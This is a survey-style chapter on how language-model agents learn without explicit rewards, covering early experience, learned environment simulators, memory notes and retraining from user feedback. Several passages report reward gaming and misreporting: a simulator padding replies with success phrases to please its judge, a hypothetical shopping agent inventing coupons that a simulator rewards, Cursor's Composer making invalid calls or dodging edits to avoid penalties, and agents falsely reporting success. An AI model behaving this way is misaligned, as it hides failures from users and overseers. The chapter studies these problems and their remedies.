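Live reinforcement learning needs a reward and many attempts, but real services often don't provide the first or allow the second. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled it in correctly. Even without a score, the environment's response to an action contains information. An agent can learn from these responses directly, or developers can use them to build a simulator where the agent can practise.

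### Trying other actions at logged steps

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add a limited amount of live interaction to a log of expert runs. At each logged step, the model proposes several actions that differ from the expert's. The researchers run each one in the environment and record what happens next. They call these records early experience, and the model can learn from them in two ways.

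In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the results. If $s_i$ is a logged state, $a_i^j$ an alternative action and $s_i^j$ the state that follows, training lowers

$$L = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

and the same model then goes through ordinary cloning. An agent that books flights, for example, would learn to predict the error message that follows an invalid date.

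In self-reflection, the model compares the results of the expert's action with those of an alternative and explains why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. In one example with a $20 budget, the expert clicks a blue shirt for $15 and the alternative is a red one for $30. The model explains that the red shirt exceeds the budget.

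Both methods work without a reward, but they need an environment in which the agent can act, preferably one that can return to each logged state. Trying four alternatives at each of 10,000 logged steps takes 40,000 extra actions. Some of these may be clicks on "Buy", so the shopping agent would need a resettable copy of the shop.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, were:

| Environment | Untrained | Imitation | Prediction | Reflection |
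|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (function calls) | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
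| WebArena-Lite | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

SearchQA measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and the other figures are success rates. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both methods beat imitation for every model in every environment, by an average of 5.0 points for prediction and 6.5 for reflection. Reflection helped most with TravelPlanner, where the agent must satisfy several constraints at once. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms, such as the 3.6 points on WebArena-Lite, which amount to six tasks.

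The recorded results seem essential to the explanations. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on those explanations lowered WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%. Early experience also reduced the need for demonstrations. On WebShop, an agent trained with early experience and an eighth of the expert runs outperformed one trained to imitate all of them. Prediction kept improving as the number of alternatives grew, while reflection worked best with two to four. A larger set sometimes includes actions that would also have succeeded, so the model writes arguments against a good choice.

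The gains persisted when the environment changed moderately. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, the imitation-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.3%, compared with 78.1% after prediction and 72.7% after reflection. Across the three environments with such tests, prediction added an average of 4.8 points in unfamiliar conditions and 3.5 in familiar ones, while reflection added 4.6 and 4.1. But none of these tests moved the agent to a different kind of environment. No model exceeded 14% on function-calling tasks with missing tools, missing arguments or very long histories.

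Early experience also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues applied GRPO with identical settings to each checkpoint on WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA. After this training, the early-experience checkpoints performed better than the imitation checkpoints. Their lead grew during training on ALFWorld and sometimes shrank on the other benchmarks, but it never reversed. GRPO without a prior supervised stage performed worst and was unstable, although Xi and colleagues used this approach successfully on a 7-billion-parameter model.

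Each extra action goes only one step off the expert's path, so the shopping agent learns what appears after it clicks the rain boot but gets no practice at leaving that page.

### Predicting replies during reinforcement learning

A language model can learn to choose actions and to predict replies from the same trajectories, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, because both tasks consist of predicting the next piece of text. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, combine the two during live reinforcement learning. Their method, PaW, adds a prediction loss for the environment's replies:

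$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{pred}}, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward in a group of attempts at one task and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If all eight attempts fail, GRPO provides no learning signal, but λ is 1, so the prediction loss still trains the model on how the environment responded. As the agent improves, the prediction loss gets less weight.

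Lu and colleagues apply the prediction loss to the 75% of steps at which the agent was least certain what to do. They also replace the usual loss for each token, −log *p*, with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Web pages contain unpredictable details, such as random product codes. With the usual loss, a code with *p* = 0.001 affects the model's output more than an informative word with *p* = 0.15. With the replacement, the word's effect is about 128 times the code's. Lu and colleagues also drop tokens from the loss once *p* exceeds 0.2, so the model does not go on to memorise them.

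With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, the success rates were:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with shuffled replies | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with the usual token loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

The third row shows the effect of pairing actions with replies to other actions, which removed 72% of the gain on ALFWorld and 93% on WebShop. Most of the benefit therefore depends on learning what each action does. The fourth row shows that a poorly chosen prediction loss can make the agent worse than GRPO alone. PaW's extra computation added only about 2% to training time.

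PaW also improved transfer. After training on ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 76.3% of unseen ALFWorld tasks and 10.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.7% and 5.7% for GRPO alone. The WebShop result is weak evidence of a transferable skill because the untrained model reached 11.3% when prompted to reason before acting. Lu and colleagues ran the shuffled-reply test only in the environments used for training, so it does not show what caused the transfer.

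Prediction training transferred more to agent tasks in a larger model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model purely to predict single replies. Without any further agent training, the model's score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 62.3% to 71.3% on a function-calling benchmark, although the prediction data contained no function calling. Its written predictions during command-line tasks were also right more often (78.3% against 69.9%). In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a recipient before the server checked the delivery route, and fixed the right setting.

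*Dyna-Mind* (2025) teaches this foresight more directly. It explores several continuations in the real environment, has a model summarise the resulting tree as one passage of reasoning, and trains the agent to write similar passages by itself.

### Building a simulator from a log

A simulator replaces the environment with a language model. Training one reverses the mask used for cloning, because the loss now covers the environment's replies and leaves out the agent's actions:

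$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{\tau \in D}\sum_t \log p_\phi(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The simulator usually has to predict the reward as well. During practice, the agent writes an action and the simulator writes the next page, until the agent makes the purchase or reaches a step limit.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, whose simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model receives the task, the history and a few similar recorded steps, and generates reasoning about the action's consequences before writing the next page. The pages are simplified lists of elements instead of full web code. DreamGym also generates variations on tasks that the agent completes only some of the time, because GRPO needs groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. Without the reasoning, the trained agent's success rate on WebShop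 fell from 63.9% to 55.8%, and without the new tasks it fell to 57.3%.

Qwen-AgentWorld, a much larger project, drew on more than 10 million trajectories from command lines, software repair, web search, tool calls, phones, websites and desktop computers. The simulator's training had three stages: predicting the environment's replies, learning to reason before each prediction, and reinforcement learning. In the last stage, 90% of the reward came from a judge model and 10% from exact rules. The simulator learned to raise its score from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its replies. The rules and stricter judging instructions were meant to prevent this, because an agent that practised with such replies might mistake a failure for a success.

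A strong reasoning model can also act as a simulator without special training. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives the model tool descriptions, the expected reply format and an example trajectory.

### Testing a simulator's fidelity

The simplest test compares predicted replies with recorded ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, added a test on complete runs. An agent works inside the simulator, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40,000 to 70,000 runs by GPT-4o in each environment and tested it with seven agents:

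| Environment | Replies matched exactly | Real success | Simulated success | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text games) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

Exact matching can be too strict. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so its replay results were good despite many mismatches. WebShop was the hardest to simulate, mainly because the model could not predict search results from a large catalogue. Its success rate on replay averaged 67% of the ordinary success rate in the real environment. When Li and colleagues gave the simulator real search results at the start, this ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100% for GPT-4o.

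Most successes in the WebShop simulator held up on replay, so its errors seem to have prevented real successes more often than they produced false ones. However, GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld game in the simulator and only 69% on replay. These agents had not been trained in the simulator, and reinforcement learning there would favour any action that the simulator wrongly rewards.

For replies without a single correct wording, the Qwen Team had GPT-5.2 compare each prediction with the real reply. It accepted a different process number or timestamp but not incorrect file contents. On 2,170 held-out steps, the largest Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it was built from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. On web search it scored only 37.8, though this was the best result of any model tested.

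### What agents learn inside

Chen and colleagues trained agents in DreamGym and tested them in the real benchmarks. The success rates for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Real steps for the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
| GRPO, real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| GRPO, simulator | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
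| GRPO, simulator then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The zero in the third row excludes the recordings used to train the simulator, which were 3,600 runs for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. Across three models and two reinforcement learning algorithms, agents trained only in the simulator scored an average of 1.7 points below those trained in the real environment on WebShop and 5.6 points below on ALFWorld. With 5,000 real steps added, simulator training did better than training only in the real environment in nine of 12 comparisons. The simulator therefore looks more useful as preparation for live training than as a replacement for it.

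The "over 30%" improvement on WebArena reported in the abstract is a relative gain. Success rates after practice in the simulator alone ranged from 9.1% to 14.5%. The comparison training on the real sites was also weak, because the researchers could run only four copies of the sites at once and the automatic checks misjudged some attempts.

Results with Qwen-AgentWorld depended on the information and instructions given to the simulator. In one experiment, a 35-billion-parameter agent practised with simulated tools and then used real ones. Ordinary simulation lowered its score on Tool Decathlon, a set of tasks across 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. The Qwen Team then gave the simulator details of each environment's hidden state and instructions to introduce difficulties, such as occasional errors or incomplete results. The score rose to 36.1%, and the score on a second benchmark, MCPMark,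 rose from 21.5% to 33.8%. The experiment changed both the information and the difficulties, so it does not separate their effects.

For web search, the simulator generated consistent fictional worlds, so the agent could not answer from memory or mistake made-up facts for real ones. The agent's score on WideSearch, which requires collecting tables of facts from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine.

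The agent also picked up habits suited to the simulator. The simulated search results were designed to omit full answers, so the agent learned to open more pages, and its page requests rose from about 2.5 to 4.0 per task. With live search, they fell to 1.5. The extra reading seems to have helped on WideSearch, but an agent can pick up harmful habits from a simulator in the same way.

### The coupon that works only in the simulator

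Suppose the teacher in the logged shop entered only coupon codes it had seen on the page, and all of them worked. A simulator trained on this log may learn that entering any code lowers the price.

The agent has to buy sneakers for less than $90, but the first suitable pair costs $100. In two of eight practice attempts, it invents the coupon code SAVE20, and the simulator shows a total of $80 and rewards the purchase. The agent keeps searching in the other six attempts and finds a cheaper pair in two of them. The four apparent successes get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then gives the coupon attempts an average advantage of +1 and the searches an average of −0.33, so the update favours inventing coupons.

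Say that the agent eventually tries a coupon in 90% of attempts, that searching still works one time in three, and that the agent gives up when the real shop refuses the code:

| | Coupon attempts | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| After practice | 90% | 93% | 3% |

A developer who watched only the simulated score would see excellent progress. *EnvSimBench* (2026) describes the general problem as training against corrupted reward signals. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts differences between simulated and real environments into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. The coupon example involves both a transition error, because the price should not have fallen, and a reward error, because the purchase was over budget.

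Simulated users can be too accommodating as well. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents' success rates dropped sharply when a model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user.

### Keeping simulated practice close to reality

One remedy is to start each simulated stretch from a real logged page and stop after a few steps. If each simulated step has an independent 5% chance of a serious error, 86% of three-step stretches are free of them, but only 36% of 20-step stretches. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between an agent's total reward in the real environment and in the simulator:

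$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in any predicted reward, $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest error in the probabilities of the next page, $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward for one step, and γ discounts later rewards. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead, and 0.98 to about 50. If both errors are 0.01 and $R_{\max}$ is 1, the difference is at most 1.9 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, but 49.5 out of 50 when γ is 0.98.

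Chen and colleagues expect both errors to be small in practice. But the theorem uses the worst error for any page and action, which can be large even when average accuracy is high. For the invented coupon, $\varepsilon_P$ would be close to 1. Short stretches would not prevent this error, because it can occur in a single step.

A developer can catch this by replaying some of the agent's highest-scoring simulated runs in a safe copy of the shop after every few updates. Replaying old logged runs would not work, since none contains an invented code. If simulated success keeps rising while success on replay falls, practice should stop until the developer has added the refused coupons to the log and retrained the simulator. WebEvolver, a web agent covered in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, similarly retrains its simulator as the agent improves, but it uses only successful runs, so it would miss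 some refusals. DynaWeb mixes a small share of real expert runs into simulated practice.

Limiting uncertainty takes fewer resources because it needs no real environment. Several simulators, trained from different starting points or on different parts of the log, predict the reply to each action. When they disagree, the run ends or earns no reward. For example, if one simulator predicts that a coupon will give a discount and another predicts that it will be refused, the agent gains nothing from using it. But if every coupon in the log worked, all the simulators may confidently predict a discount for one that would be refused.

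Ordinary software can also keep track of the facts. Agent World Model, another system in the survey, stores each simulated environment in a database, and the agent's tool calls become database queries. With a table of valid coupons, the simulator would reject SAVE20 every time, provided the table matches the real shop's rules.

An agent can also use a simulator to check an irreversible action before taking it. Li and colleagues had WebShop agents simulate each purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per task, success rose for all seven agents, by 1.0 to 15.6 points. This check would approve the coupon purchase too, so an agent that has practised in one simulator needs a different simulator to check its purchases.

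### The gaps a simulator inherits

The simulator's loss, like the cloning loss, covers only what is in the log, so its output for any other action is a guess based on similar cases and the language model's earlier training. More practice in the simulator cannot show how the real shop handles an invalid code.

Li and colleagues showed that the source of the log matters. They trained one ScienceWorld simulator on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that supplied none of the runs, takes actions that a strong one seldom tries. Switching from the GPT-4o log to the mixed one raised its success on replay from 49% to 81% of its real success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the figure fell from 87% to 75%, even though that agent had supplied a quarter of the mixed log.

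A log used to train a simulator should therefore include failed and even random actions, which a log for imitation usually leaves out. Chen and colleagues added random exploration to their recordings partly for this reason. Early experience produces the same kind of data, because the agent tries actions that the expert avoided and records the replies. One refused coupon in such a log would give the simulator an example of the correct reply, but simulating the delivery form in a new shop would still require recordings from that shop or a detailed description of it.

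## Learning from new experience after deployment

Once the shopping agent is in use, it encounters the delivery forms and rejected coupons that were missing from its training log. The quickest way to learn from them is to have the scaffold store notes from earlier tasks and add the relevant ones to the prompt for the next task, without changing the model's weights. Retraining takes longer and needs many more interactions.

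### Turning trajectories into notes

Liu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, built a note-taking system (CER) around GPT-4o. It works in four steps:

1. **Distil.** The model reads a finished trajectory and writes two kinds of note. One describes a useful page, with its address and possible uses. The other describes a skill, such as sorting a list of posts, with placeholders for details that vary.
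2. **Store.** The new notes join a buffer. The model sees the existing notes first, so that it does not write the same one twice.
3. **Retrieve.** For the next task, the model picks up to five pages and five skills from the buffer.
4. **Replay.** The scaffold puts these notes into the prompt, and the agent acts as usual.

The system needs no reward, and it takes notes on failed attempts as well as successful ones. Liu and colleagues tested it on WebArena in three settings. In the offline setting, the notes came from about 40 human demonstrations of other tasks on the same sites and stayed fixed. In the online setting, the agent started with no notes and added them as it worked through the test tasks. In the hybrid setting, it started with notes from the human demonstrations and kept adding more.

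| Setting | Source of the notes | All of WebArena | Forum tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| Offline | Human demonstrations | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Online | The agent's own attempts | 33.2% | 37.7% |
| Hybrid | Both | 36.7% | 41.2% |
| Offline | Exploration by a model | – | 31.6% |
| Hybrid | Exploration and the agent's own attempts | – | 35.1% |

The human log added 9.1 points for an agent with no other experience, but only 3.5 for one that was also learning from its own attempts, so the two sources evidently overlap. The log seems to help most early on. For example, one task required finding a forum's latest post, and the online agent reached it before learning to sort posts, which the demonstrations had already covered.

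The last row suggests that careless logs can do harm. They came from a model that moved around the forum without a goal, jumping between unrelated actions. Notes from these runs helped an agent that had nothing else, but the hybrid agent that started with them did worse than the purely online one, though only by about three tasks.

WebArena suits this kind of memory because it builds up to five tasks from each template, so an agent can benefit from near-repeats. Repetition can't explain all of the gain, however, because CER also raised the share of forum templates with at least one solved task from 44.7% to 60.0%.

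### Memory for stronger models

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general strategies and warnings instead of page addresses and clicks. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, which determines what kind of lesson to extract. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on shopping tasks, but simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate led to similar results. On WebArena, the method added 8.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

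This gain almost vanished with a 2026 model. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 64.2% of WebArena tasks without memory and 64.4% with ReasoningBank. Their method, also called Hippo, reached 72.9%. It makes eight attempts at each task with the same notes. A judge flags the attempts that failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons, and a model compares all eight to write a lesson with explicit conditions for its use. If the lesson conflicts with a stored one, Hippo replaces the old entry.

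In one case, the agent succeeded in one of eight attempts to create a GitLab project and add two members. The resulting note recorded that a link for inviting team members led to documentation instead of the membership page. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts on four similar tasks, which the agent without memory had failed every time. Some of Hippo's gain may therefore come from closely related tasks.

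Song and colleagues also recommend comparing memory with plain retries. On four of the sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while Hippo averaged 71.8% on a single attempt. Retries are a serious alternative where a test can identify the successful attempt and failures do no harm, conditions that fit a code repository better than a shop.

Memory can also get worse as it grows. On a sequence of software tasks, agents using ReasoningBank or the older Agent Workflow Memory at first did better than an agent without memory, but later did worse. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries, while Hippo, a newer method, held 83. Hippo's success rate on unseen tasks was 82%, 22 percentage points above the better of the other two methods.

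A wrong lesson can hurt an agent's performance long after the agent learns it. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of learning in unfamiliar games, an agent failed to make a gem from one combination of ingredients and then wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the raw histories worked better than the more elaborate memory methods, because the agent could still use the original evidence to correct a mistaken interpretation.

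### When the site changes

A note can also be right when the agent writes it and wrong a month later. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, let agents build up memory on version 15 of GitLab and then reuse it on version 18. All the agents ran on GPT-5.3 Codex and attempted the same 180 tasks:

| Memory method | Fresh start on version 18 | Memory from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
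| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The old notes often relied on button identifiers or page layouts that no longer existed. The comparison slightly disadvantages the old notes, because the researchers discarded any new notes after each task, while the agents that started fresh could apparently build up notes on version 18 as they worked. SKILL.nb worked under the same restriction, and its performance did not drop. It stores each step as code, as a written procedure and as a statement of intent, with checks on the page before and after. If the code fails its check, the agent falls back on the written procedure, and then on the intent.

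Changes that produce no error are harder to notice. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a simulated tool, then changed one detail of the tool without announcing it. For example, they renamed a calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The calendar still accepted the old field but stored the event without participants. When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents succeeded on 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience.

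With complete documentation, agents with out-of-date experience still failed on most tasks, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they reported success. The damage was smaller when the experience sat in stored notes (a loss of 20 to 30 points compared with valid experience) than when it was in the same conversation (53 points). Xu and colleagues tried several remedies with the experience in the conversation:

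| Added to the prompt | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of the update | 50% | – |
| "Check the documentation", in the system prompt | 29% | – |
| The same instruction, beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the stored result | 91% | 69% |

Reading back the result was the only remedy that worked in both cases, though it more than doubled the number of model calls. The shopping agent would do this by comparing the basket with the request before clicking "Buy".

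### What usage logs leave out

Retraining on logs of real use can change habits that notes do not, but the logs are a biased sample because they contain only the tasks users brought and the actions the current agent took. If the agent keeps failing at gift orders, people stop asking for them, and the next training set has fewer examples of the tasks that need work. If the agent never opens the size guide, the logs cannot show whether the guide would have prevented returns.

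Silence is a further problem. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 600 right. Of the satisfied users, 40% leave a positive rating. Most of the dissatisfied ones close the page, and only 10% stay to leave a negative rating:

| | Right purchase | Wrong purchase or none |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 600 | 400 |
| Rated | 240 | 40 |
| No rating | 360 | 360 |

Among the rated requests, 240 of 280 succeeded, or 86%. Counting silence as success gives 96%, and counting it as failure gives 24%. The true rate is 60%. With *q* for the true success rate, $\hat q$ for the rate among rated requests, and $r_s$ and $r_f$ for the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who leave a rating,

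$$\frac{\hat q}{1-\hat q} = \frac{r_s}{r_f} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

so the odds of success look four times as high as they are. A worse agent can even look better. If an update lowers true success to 55% but annoys people so much that only 5% of the dissatisfied leave a rating, the success rate among rated requests rises to 91%.

The developer can correct this by grading a random sample of all requests, rated or not, checking what was ordered and whether it was returned. A sample of 200 would estimate the true rate of 60% to within about 7 points. To learn about untried actions, the developer can randomise some harmless choices and record their probabilities. Off-policy evaluation also needs these probabilities. YouTube logs such probabilities for its recommendations, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

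### Cursor's updates from user responses

Few developers have published details of how they retrain agents on user responses. The fullest accounts are blog posts by Cursor, a code editor company, and they don't include sample sizes or error margins.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In its simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is *p* − 0.25, so the model learns to show nothing when *p* is below 25%. The method needs data from the current model, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each checkpoint and collect data for the next step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming the same number of requests,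 users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came mostly from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

Developers also have to choose how to label a user's silence here. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reconstruction of this kind of training. The software records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still considering the suggestion.

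Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts user responses into rewards, updates the weights and checks the new checkpoint on test suites before release. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

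Two failures show how the reward can go wrong. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those attempts earned no penalty, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The team saw in monitoring that the share of responses with edits had fallen steeply, and changed the reward.

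Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulator. That is plausible for visible failures, but a user may keep code with a hidden bug for weeks. Most users respond to Composer within an hour, but feedback on longer tasks will be scarcer. User data has not replaced other training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and GitHub uses a grading model to compute the reward for its own edit suggestions.

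### Signs of drift

Developers should track results separately for each site and tool, because a broken checkout at one shop can barely change the overall average. Error counts alone are not enough, since the renamed calendar field produced no errors.

| Sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| More failed tool calls or longer attempts on one site | A new interface | Recheck the notes for that site |
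| The stored result differs from the request, without an error | A silent change in a tool | Add a read-back step and block irreversible actions |
| The agent does better with its notes switched off | Out-of-date or wrong notes | Retire them |
| Fewer actions or more questions after an update | A loophole in the reward | Return to the previous version |
| Requests of a new kind | A change in what users want | Add such tasks to the tests |

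Detecting the third sign requires running a small, randomly chosen share of tasks without notes. Notes about exact positions should be checked most often. *MobiAgent* (2025), a system for phone agents, compares the content of a screen element with its stored version before repeating a recorded tap, and drops the recorded action if the content has changed.

Teacher corrections are worth the effort when a failure keeps recurring after the old notes are gone and the agent almost never recovers on its own. If it sometimes recovers, its own successes may provide enough examples.

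### Testing an update against the version in use

A change to the notes needs testing as much as a change to the weights. When El Hattami and colleagues let each memory method repair its failures, the repairs broke 15.0% of previously passing tasks for ReasoningBank and 17.0% for Agent Workflow Memory, compared with 4.2% for SKILL.nb, which validates each repair before accepting it. An updated agent should therefore first repeat a fixed set of tasks that the current version can do. It can then run alongside the current version on real requests, proposing actions that the scaffold does not carry out. These shadow runs reveal malformed calls and odd choices, but not how an attempt would have ended.

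The final test is a randomised comparison on live traffic. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes two-week tests of an agent that the shopping platform Taobao uses in marketing. Each version received 5% of the traffic, and every user stayed with one version throughout. If the agent keeps notes, each version also needs its own memory, or the old version will use lessons from the new one.

Such tests need a lot of graded tasks. With success rates around 60%, it takes about 4,600 tasks per version to measure a difference to within 2 percentage points, and more if many tasks come from the same users. The tests should also change one component at a time where possible. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a test on Taobao's live-shopping service with nearly two million visitors. The new system increased views of product pages, but it differed from the old one in its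 model, scaffold and routing, so even a test that large could not show which change had helped. Page views are also a weak measure of success for a shopping agent, because a customer who is repeatedly shown the wrong sneakers may open more pages than one who finds the right pair.
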